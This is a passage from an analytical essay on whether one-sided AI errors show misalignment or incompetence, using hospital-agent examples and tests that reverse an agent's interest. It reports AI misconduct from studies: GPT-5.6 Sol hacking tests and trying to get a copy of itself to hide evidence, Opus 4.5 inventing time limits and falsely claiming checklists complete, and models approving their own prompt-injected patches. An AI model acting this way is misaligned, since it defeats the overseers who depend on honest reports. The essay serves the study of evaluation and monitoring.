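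Greenblatt found the 20 percent rate alarming and called it similar to the rates of earlier models. The figures for Opus 4.6 suggest a larger improvement than he allowed for. They don't settle his broader complaint that companies keep improving their scores on existing tests, while the problems he describes arise on long, unusual tasks that those tests may not cover.

Anthropic also rated the models' honesty in coding work on a scale from 0 to 10, and Mythos Preview scored 10.0 in at least one condition. That score could mean that the model was perfectly honest or that the grader couldn't detect its remaining dishonesty.

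Reports on later models are mostly less specific. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read that model's card as showing that it was considerably more honest, especially when working as an agent. R&D World reported that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 card that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and said that their underlying model matched or beat recent models on most alignment measures, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Users can't tell from such a broad claim how often the model will report unfinished work as done.

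### How to score a model that cheats

The way an evaluator classifies errors can also change how capable a model appears. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

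Some of this cheating was elaborate. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would later face. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
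|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, even if the model could have done the task honestly, so this method may underestimate its ability. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

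METR defines cheating by what the model does, such as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. The definition doesn't mention motive. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result.

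METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A company that retrains a model whenever its monitors catch something is like the hospital's clerk. Fewer detected errors could mean the model has improved, or that its remaining errors are the ones the monitors miss.

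### Errors with no goal behind them

Suppose Greenblatt is right that his models were following habits and did not represent looking successful as a goal. Christiano defined alignment by what a system is trying to do, and it is unclear whether a collection of habits is trying to look good. Under that definition, omitting something without saying so may be just a bad method, like using 22/7 for π.

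The two habits have different causes. The coin agent uses 22/7 regardless of how that affects its rating, whereas B's silent omissions became common because they got past the clerk. The reward explains the direction of B's errors even if nothing inside B represents the reward. The DeepMind safety plan counts an "instinctive" bias from training as misalignment, so its definition covers such cases. The criterion covers them too, provided the errors exceed the honest baseline in a direction the auditor wrote down beforehand. That verdict on the errors seems right to me, but it doesn't justify any conclusion about a hidden plan.

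Whether a model represents looking successful as a goal still matters for predicting what it will do next. A model that has only habits should look successful in ways that training happened to reward, while one that pursues apparent success should find new ways when someone blocks the old ones. Opus 4.5 may have done this when Greenblatt tried to stop it from quitting early. When he made it follow a checklist, it cited time limits that didn't exist or listed problems as future work. When he let it exit only after stating that the checklist was complete, it sometimes said so falsely. This could be flexible pursuit of a goal, or the model could simply have learned many excuses.

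The evidence of a represented goal is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can hardly extract information about hidden tests without representing how the grading works, and METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. But Sol may have misunderstood its instructions and taken a high score to be the task. An evaluator could check this by stating explicitly that such tricks don't count, as Anthropic did with its impossible tasks.

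The clerk example also complicates the division between incompetence and misalignment. Silent omission spread because B's honest attempts at the hard items failed visibly 20 percent of the time. If B became good enough at finding those items to pass 95 percent of the time, the same clerk and training would gradually eliminate the omissions. B's lack of skill and the clerk's blind spot together produced the tilt, so the hospital could reduce it by fixing either one. Improving B's skill would help only until the hospital gave B harder orders, which fits Greenblatt's observation that the problems are worst near the limits of what a model can do.

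## Honest heuristics that are biased

The agent that values gold coins with 22/7 could fix its error with almost no effort. A *heuristic* is a rule that replaces a full calculation and takes much less computation. Some biased heuristics are harder to fault, because they serve the principal better than any unbiased rule the agent could use instead. The criterion must therefore excuse these heuristics without also excusing an agent that favors its own rating.

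### A biased estimate can be closer to the truth

Suppose a supplier's deliveries take, on average, one day longer than promised. The purchasing agent has only a few records, so its estimate of the delay depends heavily on which deliveries they cover. The estimate is correct on average but has a variance of 4. Now suppose the agent halves every estimate.

| | Average estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
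|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | 1 day | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Halved estimate | 0.5 days | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

Halving an estimate halves its scatter, which divides the variance by four. The agent now understates the delay by half a day on average, but its expected squared error is less than a third of what it was. With this much scatter, halving lowers the expected squared error whenever the true delay is under about 3.5 days.

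This bias can remain even if, as Hanson argues, an agent that wants accuracy will remove its average error. Adding half a day to every halved estimate would lower the agent's expected squared error further, from 1.25 to 1, but the agent could choose that correction only if it already knew this supplier's true delay. A single correction for all suppliers would still be wrong for many of them, as Hanson's model allows. Even an agent with unlimited computation might shrink its estimates if its records were this poor, so some of the bias isn't approximation error.

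The same tradeoff affects how complicated a rule should be. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple one was best at predicting the other days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve they knew. A curve too simple to match the true one, and therefore biased, predicted better than a very flexible curve with no bias, because the flexible curve had fitted the chance variation in each sample. This kind of variance comes from the data the agent happened to see, whereas the variance in the language-model experiments came from running one trained model repeatedly.

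One of their heuristics, *take-the-best*, judges which of two things is larger by checking clues one at a time, starting with the most reliable. To compare two cities, it might check whether each has a soccer team in the top league. It bases its answer on the first clue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that, averaged over 20 studies, it used 2.4 clues per decision and predicted more accurately than a standard statistical method that used 7.7.

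Such rules don't always perform better. In one artificial environment, take-the-best did worse than a more thorough version of the same rule. An agent that defends a biased rule on these grounds therefore has to show that the rule suits the task, preferably by testing it on cases not used to build it.

### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy isn't always what the principal needs most. Suppose a maintenance agent watches the hospital's machines. A missed fault costs the hospital 10 and a false alarm costs 1. If the agent thinks a machine has probability p of being faulty, staying silent costs 10p on average and raising the alarm costs 1 − p. It should raise the alarm when

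10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

Suppose each of 100 machines has a 10 percent chance of a fault, and missing a fault does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. An agent that raises the alarm for every machine makes about 90 errors, all false alarms, which do 90 units of harm. An agent that stays silent makes about 10 errors, which do 100 units of harm. The better policy therefore makes nine times as many errors.

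In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed that evolution built biases of this kind into human judgment. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) give the example of an animal that sees something that could be a snake or a stick. They assume that sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and that ignoring a snake can be up to 50 times as harmful as fleeing from a stick. If it is 50 times as harmful, the animal should flee even when a stick would be more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. At that point, the chance of a snake is only about 2 percent. Haselton and Nettle compare this to a smoke detector, which people tune to give some false alarms so that it won't miss a fire.

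McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, noticed a gap in this theory. When one error is more harmful than the other, the difference justifies a biased action but doesn't by itself justify a biased belief. If something is flying toward you, it is better to duck too early than too late. It is better still to know exactly when it will arrive and then decide how early to duck. A false belief helps only if something prevents the agent from forming the correct one, for example if that would take too much computation.

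Auditors can therefore test an AI agent by asking for its estimate as well as its recommendation. An honest maintenance agent can report a 10 percent chance of a fault and still recommend an inspection. If it reports 60 percent to make sure somebody comes, the unequal costs justify the recommendation but not the figure.

McKay and Efferson also show that we can infer little about the agent's beliefs from its alarms alone. An agent that always takes the action with the better expected result will raise an alarm when it thinks the probability of a fault is above 1/(1 + z), where z is how many times worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. This threshold falls from 50 percent when the two errors are equally bad to 25 percent when a missed fault is 3 times worse and 9 percent when it is 10 times worse. An agent that raises many alarms may think that faults are common, or it may think that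 they are rare but serious. If the hospital rates the agent on the number of faults it reports, the agent may also be padding its record.

### Stopping before the estimate is right

The heuristic of starting from a number and adjusting it can also save time, but people often stay too close to that number, even when they know it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates.

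Anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to a first guess, looks irrational, but Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, showed how it could come from a sensible use of limited time. They modeled estimation as a series of random changes to a first guess. The influence of that guess disappears if the process runs long enough, but the estimate can be reasonably accurate long before then. An agent with little time may therefore do best to stop while its estimate is still biased toward its starting point. In a later version of the model, from *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder and colleagues, 2017), the number of adjustments that minimizes the combined penalty for time and error is very small.

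A simplified example shows why. Suppose an agent's first guess is 100 units too low and each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The agent loses 1 point for each unit of error and 5 points for each adjustment. The first adjustment reduces the error penalty by 20 points and the seventh by about 5.2, but the eighth would reduce it by only 4.2. The agent should therefore stop after seven, when its estimate is still 21 units too low. If it lost 10 points for each adjustment, it should stop after four, when the estimate is 41 units too low.

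*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on people. Twenty-four participants predicted when someone would catch a bus, after studying the timetable and ten earlier departures. In some rounds they lost points for every second they took, and in some they lost points for inaccurate predictions. The researchers estimated how far the participants moved from their first guess toward the correct answer.

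| | Errors were free | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time was free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time cost points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

People adjusted more when errors were penalized heavily and less when taking time was. A second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the anchor, gave the same result. The percentages are harder to interpret. Nobody could know exactly how late a particular bus would be, so even an ideal predictor would have guessed too high for the shortest delays and too low for the longest, which looks like anchoring. But this uncertainty can't easily explain why the pattern changed with the incentives, because the buses were equally unpredictable in every condition. The participants also weren't perfectly efficient. When they lost points for time but not for errors, the best strategy was to answer immediately, but they still adjusted about a fifth of the way.

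An agent that knows it stops adjusting early could try to correct the bias by enlarging every adjustment. If it usually covers 40 percent of the distance, it could multiply each adjustment by 2.5. That would also multiply the random part of the estimate by 2.5 and its variance by 6.25, so leaving some bias may again be the better choice.

An auditor can check this explanation by giving the purchasing agent more time. If the agent overstates savings because it starts from last year's prices and runs out of time, the overstatement should shrink. It also matters whose time the agent is saving. The hospital might be willing to pay for another hour of computation before placing a large order. An agent that stopped early because its developer rewarded it for finishing quickly would be pursuing a proxy goal, even if it never exaggerated anything.

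### Three agents with the same error

Suppose the hospital is trying out three agents and will give one a contract to manage its deliveries. It prefers agents that quote short delivery times. An order takes 10 days, but all three agents quote 8.

- The *records agent* uses a rule that its developer fitted to old delivery records, from before the roads became busier. It has no newer data.
- The *trained agent* has recent data, but its developer rewarded it for short quotes. It learned a habit of quoting low and has no plan to win anything.
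- The *bidding agent* correctly works out that the order will take 10 days. It quotes 8 because it wants the contract.

A short quote helps each agent's chances, so all three have a tilt of 2 days. No statistical test on the quotes alone could tell them apart. The honest baseline helps, because a neutral agent with only the old records would also quote 8 days, while one with recent data and no reward for short quotes would quote 10. But to build these comparison agents, the auditor must first decide which causes of bias are innocent.

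Researchers have faced the same problem with human estimates. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. The cost estimates used to decide whether to build were so systematically low that the researchers ruled out error and concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". However, a one-sided pattern rules out only errors that are equally likely to go either way. An outdated price list would also produce underestimates, and so would the optimizer's curse, if governments tend to build whichever projects look cheapest.

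The dispute continued for years. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Flyvbjerg attributes the overruns either to excessive optimism or to deliberate underestimation by people who want funding, and the engineering professor Peter Love remained unpersuaded. The British government now adjusts estimates for optimism, among other reforms. This corrects an honest bias without anyone having to determine the motive, but a promoter who wants the project built can offset the adjustment by starting with a lower estimate.

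### Four versions of the criterion

The criterion could treat biased heuristics in at least four ways:

1. Any tilt counts as misalignment.
2. A tilt counts unless it serves the principal.
3. A tilt counts only if the agent, its training or its developer adopted or kept the rule because it favors the proxy goal.
4. A tilt counts if the agent keeps the rule after learning of the bias.

The table applies them to the three delivery agents and to the maintenance agent, assuming that the hospital rates the maintenance agent on the number of faults it reports. The maintenance agent's false alarms then improve its rating, even if it raises them only because missed faults are expensive.

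| Agent | Any tilt | Unless it serves the principal | Adopted or kept for the proxy goal | Kept after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Misaligned | Misaligned | Incompetent | Depends on its response |
| Trained agent | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Depends on its response |
| Bidding agent | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned, because it already knew |
| Honest maintenance agent | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Not misaligned | Misaligned |

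The version that counts any tilt is the easiest to apply. The auditor needs only the errors and a direction fixed in advance, and the agent's explanations can't change the result. But good rules can fail this version. To pass, the maintenance agent would have to balance its false alarms with missed faults that cost the hospital ten times as much. An agent that halves its estimates of delays would have to return to the full estimates, which have more than three times the squared error. It makes more sense to treat a tilt as a reason to investigate.

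Excusing any tilt that serves the principal protects the maintenance agent, but it turns the criterion into a test of harm. The records agent did its best with the data it had, but it fails this test because the hospital may run out of supplies while waiting two extra days. It can also be hard to tell what serves the hospital. Suppose the records agent's only alternative is to average two recent deliveries. If single delivery times have a standard deviation of 4 days, that average has an expected squared error of 8. The old rule's squared bias is only 4 and its variance is small, so the hospital is better off with the rule even though the tilt itself doesn't help.

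An agent that reports imaginary faults to improve its rating can use this exception as an excuse by claiming that it was being careful. The hospital can test that claim with the threshold of 1/11. Every justified alarm has at least a 1 in 11 chance of being right, so an agent with accurate probabilities should raise no more than about ten false alarms for each real fault it reports in the long run. If the hospital finds fifty false alarms for each real fault, caution can't be the whole explanation. The agent may be padding its record, or it may be bad at judging probabilities. The hospital has to state beforehand how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm, because the same record would look fine if a missed fault were 50 times worse.

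### Why the agent has the rule

The third version gives the best verdicts because it depends on why the agent has the rule. The records agent would have used the same rule if no contract had been at stake. The trained agent has its habit because short quotes earned a reward, even if it doesn't know this. The bidding agent picked its figure to win. The maintenance agent is cautious because of the harm faults do to the hospital, and it would be equally cautious if nobody rated it.

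The evidence is hard to find. The bidding agent's reasoning might contain its true estimate of 10 days, but the trained agent may have no truer estimate to reveal, so the auditor would need its training records or a version of it that never received the reward. The auditor could get evidence about all three by changing which errors benefit the agent and checking whether its quotes change too.

An honest rule can also favor an agent by luck. If the records agent wins the contract, it profits from its mistake, but the mistake still counts as incompetence under the third version. That seems right if the agent benefited only by luck. But suppose the developer fits a rule to each of five sets of old records and keeps the rule that wins the most contracts. The developer may never check the rules for bias and may believe that the winning rule is the best. The rule then survives because its quotes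 are short, much as silent omissions spread because they got past the clerk. The auditor therefore has to examine how people selected the agent as well as what the agent does.

An agent that chooses among several defensible rules is harder to judge. It might base a quote on the supplier's last five deliveries, on all deliveries this year or on deliveries of similar goods. Suppose each method is unbiased and the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 days. An agent that always uses the shortest of the three quotes will be about 2 days too low on average. It would match the other agents' 20 percent error without using a bad method. Krawczyk suspected that psychologists do something similar when they sincerely prefer whichever analysis gives a significant result.

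The choices together can reveal this even though no single quote would, because each quote has a respectable method behind it. If a neutral agent were equally likely to prefer any of the three methods, it would pick the one with the shortest quote about a third of the time. The chance of it doing so on at least eight of ten orders is about 0.3 percent. To prevent this, the hospital could require the agent to name its method before it sees the three results. A record of eight convenient choices still wouldn't show whether the agent knew what it was doing, but the third version doesn't require the agent to have known.

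### Telling the agent about the bias

The fourth version is easier to test. The auditor tells the agents that their quotes are 20 percent too low and watches what they do. Each agent could fix its quotes by dividing them by 0.8, which turns 8 days into 10. After that, a lack of information or computation isn't much of an excuse for the error. Regulators do something similar when they require a firm to justify a one-sided error it already knows about.

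Refusing to change isn't always bad. If the hospital tells the maintenance agent that 90 percent of its alarms are false, the agent should keep its threshold and explain the costs. The agent that halves its estimates also has a good reason not to change. The fourth version therefore needs an exception for rules that still serve the principal once everyone knows about the bias. The agent may also reasonably doubt the auditor's figures, especially if they come from only a few orders.

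Compliance can mislead in the other direction, because the bidding agent has every reason to correct its quotes once it knows that the hospital is checking, and it may return to the old ones later. The test also gives agents a reason not to learn about their own biases. An agent that never compares its quotes with actual delivery times could be judged innocent indefinitely, so the auditor should treat an agent as knowing what it could easily have found out.

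Many AI agents keep no memory between tasks, so one may accept the correction on Monday and make the same error on Tuesday. Repeating the error for that reason would be poor evidence that the agent is misaligned. But the developer remembers the correction and can retrain the agent or add the correction to its instructions. If the developer leaves the bias in place because short quotes win contracts, the third version applies.

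The fourth version is therefore most useful for gathering evidence for the third. An agent that corrects its quotes, and keeps them correct when nobody appears to be checking, was probably just mistaken. If it agrees that its quotes are too low but finds a new reason for each low quote, the auditor should look harder at what its training rewarded.

### Honest errors that nobody catches

An error classified as incompetence can still be dangerous. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on aligning more powerful AI. Each generation of agents would help people judge whether the next one is safe to deploy. The researchers assume that the agents aren't *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the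 plan could still lead everyone to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

The trouble comes from tasks that have no clear standard of success and people judge badly. An agent can check whether its code runs, but it is much harder to decide what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. If people's judgments are systematically wrong, agents that learn from them will make systematic errors too, and human reviewers are likely to miss those errors.

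Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to find than human researchers' errors. Training for approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss, as it did with the hospital's clerk. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read, and some of their arguments may be too complicated for people to follow.

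Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model isn't scheming, and reviewers began with even odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, leaving the chance at about 33 percent. Bowkis and colleagues describe this situation, though the numbers here are invented. Copies of one model share their training and may share its blind spots, so their mistakes are likely to be related.

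An agent that treats related papers as independent will be too confident in whichever conclusion they support. It will call some dangerous models safe and some safe models dangerous, perhaps equally often, so a test of tilt could miss the problem completely. But developers deploy only the models that seem safe, so calling a dangerous model safe is the error that can cause a disaster. Scientists in other fields can often correct such mistakes through later experiments, but here the later experiment might be the deployment of a misaligned AI.

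Some of the errors the paper describes are not innocent under the third version of the criterion. If training for approval leaves flaws that make research look better than it is, those flaws exist because they favored the proxy goal. The paper's examples from current models also include cheating on impossible coding tasks and falsely claiming to have finished the work, which are not honest mistakes. Strange filenames and shared blind spots are better examples of incompetence. The paper presents an argument and doesn't measure whether AI research contains more undetected errors than human research. The researchers suggest testing this on finished research projects that have known results and that the agent hasn't seen.

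They see two main ways to reduce the danger. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but they would need to check the agents' work on hard tasks to know whether it had. Developers could also divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check. Some of these would still be difficult, and existing methods don't provide a way to recombine them when their errors are correlated.

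The commenter under Greenblatt's post who thought innocent mistakes might be the more serious problem had a related reason. When an AI exaggerates its success, users can often see this on ordinary tasks and complain, so developers have the evidence and the motive to fix it. Developers get no such warning about innocent mistakes on the hardest problems.

The argument doesn't make misalignment less important, since an agent that isn't trying could fail on those problems too. Honesty would even help with some of the incompetence, because an honest agent can report which steps it couldn't verify, but it can't warn anyone about a mistake it believes is correct.

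## Reversing the agent's interest to see whether the error follows

The hospital's three delivery agents all quoted 8 days for an order that takes 10, which helped each of them win the contract. The hospital could learn more by announcing that the longest quote will win. The agent that relies on old delivery records would still quote 8 days, because it doesn't consider how the contract is awarded. The agent that knew the true figure and lowered it to win would now quote more than 10. The test changes only which direction of error benefits the agent, while the order, the data and the time available stay the same.

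A one-sided error is a *fixed bias* if it keeps its direction when the agent's interest reverses, and an *interest-following bias* if it reverses too. Many agents probably have some of each, so the hospital needs a way to separate the two biases.

### Separating the two biases

Suppose an AI purchasing agent forecasts the price of a carton of gloves for a hospital. On a random half of the orders, the hospital gives the agent a better rating the further the final bill falls below the forecast, so the agent benefits from forecasting high. On the other half, the hospital gives better ratings for lower forecasts. The agent's forecasts are $6 too high on average in the first group of orders and $2 too high in the second.

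Let F be the fixed bias and I the interest-following bias. If the agent's interest pulls equally hard in both directions, then

F + I = 6 and F − I = 2

Adding the equations gives F = (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and subtracting them gives I = (6 − 2)/2 = 2. The agent forecasts $4 too high whatever its rating depends on, perhaps because it uses old prices. Its interest then moves the forecast $2 up or down.

An auditor who saw only the orders where high forecasts helped the agent would have measured a tilt of $6 and might have blamed all of it on the rating. On the other orders, the errors hurt the agent by $2 on average, so an auditor who saw only those might have called the agent honest. Averaged over both halves, the tilt is (6 − 2)/2 = $2, which is the interest-following bias. The fixed bias cancels because it helps the agent on one half as much as it hurts on the other. An honest agent's expected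 tilt over the whole batch is therefore zero, so the hospital doesn't have to build a comparison agent or decide which of the agent's old habits are innocent.

| Mean error when high forecasts pay | Mean error when low forecasts pay | Fixed bias | Interest-following bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| +6 | −6 | 0 | 6 |
| +6 | +2 | 4 | 2 |
| +2 | +6 | 4 | −2 |

The agent in the last row leans against its own interest, as an agent might if it expected suspicion and overcorrected.

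The pull may not be equal in both directions. Perhaps the agent's fixed bias is $2, and it adds $4 when high forecasts are rewarded but makes no adjustment when low ones are. Its mean errors would again be +$6 and +$2. The formula would still give the right average pull, since $4 and $0 average $2, but it would overstate the fixed bias by $2. A third batch of orders with no rating attached would reveal this, because those forecasts would be $2 too high instead of $4.

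Reversal takes fewer observations with an AI agent than with a person, because the hospital can give the same order to two fresh copies of the agent, one under each rating, and compare their forecasts. A person given the same order twice would remember the first forecast. If the errors have a standard deviation of $10, the hospital needs about 200 separate orders, half under each rating, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $2 bias that follows the agent's interest. If three quarters of the variance comes from the order itself and would affect both copies equally, 25 orders run twice would give the same chance.

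### Changing the interest and nothing else

An honest agent may treat its rating as information about what the hospital wants. If the hospital starts rewarding its maintenance agent for raising few alarms, the agent could reasonably conclude that false alarms are more of a nuisance than it had thought. It would then raise fewer alarms for the hospital's sake, and its behavior would follow its interest without any bad motive. The hospital can reduce this problem by stating how harmful each kind of error is in both versions of the test, and by asking for an estimate as well as a recommendation.

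The hospital should also keep the task the same when it reverses the agent's interest. Suppose it asked for the cheapest supplier in one version and the most expensive in the other. Because of the optimizer's curse, an honest agent would tend to pick a supplier whose price it had underestimated in the first version and overestimated in the second. Its errors would change sign even though it had no stake in either answer. It is safer for the auditor to choose the supplier and ask the agent only for that supplier's price.

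### People who add badly when it pays

Economists have run experiments like this on people. In *Motivated Errors*, Exley and Kessler (2022) studied 5,432 people to see whether they make more mistakes when a mistake gives them an excuse to be selfish.

In the simplest task, people chose between money for themselves and a bundle of several amounts for a charity. Some bundles listed a fifth amount of zero, which didn't change the total. Adding the zero made people about 6 percentage points less likely to choose the charity's bundle. When the money on both sides went to charity, adding the zero had almost no effect, making people about 1 point more likely to choose the bundle. Adults can add zero, and if the longer list had confused people, it should have done so in both versions.

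People also responded less to a real increase in the bundle's total when the alternative was money for themselves. Adding a fifth amount that raised the total made them 11 points more likely to choose the bundle in that case, compared with 28 points when the alternative also went to charity.

This comparison only adds or removes the selfish motive, so it doesn't show what happens when the motive is reversed. The harder tasks come closer to showing that. They involved anchoring and *correlation neglect*, which means treating pieces of information that repeat one another as if they were independent. People make both mistakes even without a selfish reason, but Exley and Kessler found that a selfish motive could make them either worse or milder. A natural bias that grows when it is useful and shrinks when it isn't follows the same pattern as the purchasing agent's errors of +6 and +2. An auditor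 would call such a bias honest after checking only whether people still made the error when it didn't help them, but selfish after checking only the cases where it did.

The researchers describe their results as consistent with people "acting confused as a justification for selfish behavior". The phrase suggests that people were pretending, but their choices alone can't show whether they knew what they were doing. Exley and Kessler published their final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2024. In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) then reran the original code on the original data. They reproduced every reported result, but essential data on individual participants were missing, so they couldn't fully test whether the results depend on how one analyzes the data.

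*Motivated mislearning* (2024) reports an experiment in which the motive was pride. People received signals about their own performance on an IQ test, and some of the signals might only have repeated earlier ones. People neglected this possibility more when the signals were flattering than when they were unflattering. The difference disappeared when the signals weren't about the person. The flattering mistakes didn't significantly distort people's later beliefs about their own performance, perhaps because the difference was only moderate. An auditor who checks only an agent's final answers could miss a similar bias in an intermediate step.

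### Models that prefer their own answers

Researchers can give a person a stake in the result by paying them, but giving a language model a stake is harder, so many studies use authorship instead. Researchers ask a model to judge several texts, one of which it wrote, and check whether it favors its own.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) defined *self-preference* as a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over texts from people and other models, and *self-recognition* as its ability to tell which texts are its own. They found that GPT-4 could recognize its own summaries, and they linked self-recognition to self-preference. They avoided claiming that a model has any notion of itself. A model can prefer its own texts without recognizing them, just as a reader can prefer one anonymous author to another.

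Early studies of this kind had trouble separating a model's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) gives the example of a model that always writes better answers than a much weaker rival. It should prefer its own answer every time, but simply counting those preferences would make it look like a narcissist.

A model that judges its own answers against a rival's may choose itself more often because its answers are better. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the rival answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model is right on 32 questions, and only the rival is right on 12. On those 44 questions, a perfect judge would prefer the model's answer 73 percent of the time, so a model that chose itself at that rate might have no bias.

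*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates *legitimate* self-preference, in which a model favors its own answer because it is better, from *harmful* self-preference, in which the answer it favors is objectively worse. Models that were better at a task were also better judges of it, and much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference remained, mainly on questions that the judging model had answered badly. Stronger models answered wrongly less often, but when they did, they favored their own wrong answers more strongly. Harmful self-preference decreased when models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before judging.

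Harmful self-preference can arise without self-interest, though. A model that has learned a false chemical formula will write that formula and then mark it as correct. It would mark a rival's answer correct too if the rival made the same mistake. This would produce harmful self-preference where the study found it, on questions the model gets wrong. A better test would keep the text the same and change only whether the model identifies it as its own.

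### Models that grade their own actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their question was practical because coding agents often review their own changes before anyone merges them, and some safety systems ask a model whether the action it has just proposed is too risky to carry out.

The researchers compared how the model rated an action when it was presented in two ways. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other condition, it appeared as something the model had already done in the same conversation, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in its next one. Sometimes the model had really produced the action, and sometimes the researchers had inserted another model's work as if the model had produced it.

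The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect appeared in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. For example, the researchers planted code comments with instructions to do something insecure (*prompt injection*) and kept the patches in which the model complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when reviewing it as its own earlier work.

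Another test used the software problems from SWE-bench. The researchers measured the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| When the model rates its own patch | Separation of working from broken patches |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its next reply | 0.92 |
| In the same reply | 0.89 |

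The models became less accurate because they inflated their ratings of broken patches more than their ratings of working ones. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but at 0 when it had just sent the email itself. Large shifts in the other direction also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

Since the patch is the same in both conditions, a preference for better work can't explain the difference. The same model recognized the problem in a new conversation, so a false belief about the code can't explain it either, unless the belief came from the original conversation. But these results don't establish self-interest.

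Telling a model outright that it had written the action had very little effect, which counts against the idea that the model wanted its own work to pass. Such a model should have become more lenient when told this, at least if it believed the statement. The leniency depended instead on the structure of the conversation. It was strongest when the model really had just produced the action, and much weaker or absent when another model's work was in the same position. Khullar and colleagues compare this with commitment in people, who stick with a failing course of action because they started it. A model might also have learned from ordinary text that speakers seldom contradict what they have just said.

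They add that the bias probably has different causes from deliberate collusion, in which copies of a scheming model would cover for one another, but that the consequences are similar. In both cases, a bad action gets approved because the same model produced it and checked it.

Reversing the model's interest could help decide between these explanations. The hospital could tell the model in one version that it will be rated on how many of its patches pass review, and in another that it will be rated on how many faults it finds in them. Suppose a patch deserves 3 out of 10, and the model gives it 7 in the first version and 6 in the second. The average score is 6.5, so the fixed bias is 3.5 points, and the model's interest moves the score only half a point either way. Most of the error would then come from the model standing by what it had said, and the hospital could fix most of that easily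 by having the model review the patch in a new conversation.

The study varied how much hidden reasoning the models could do before rating and found no consistent improvement. Longer reasoning did help in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but the two studies measured different errors. Reasoning may help a model notice that its answer to a question is wrong without reducing its bias toward an action it has already taken.

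The researchers also warn about ordinary tests of AI monitors, which use a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced. The bias is weak on such examples, so a monitor can look reliable in the test but approve its own bad actions once deployed.

### Bloom's measurements of self-preference

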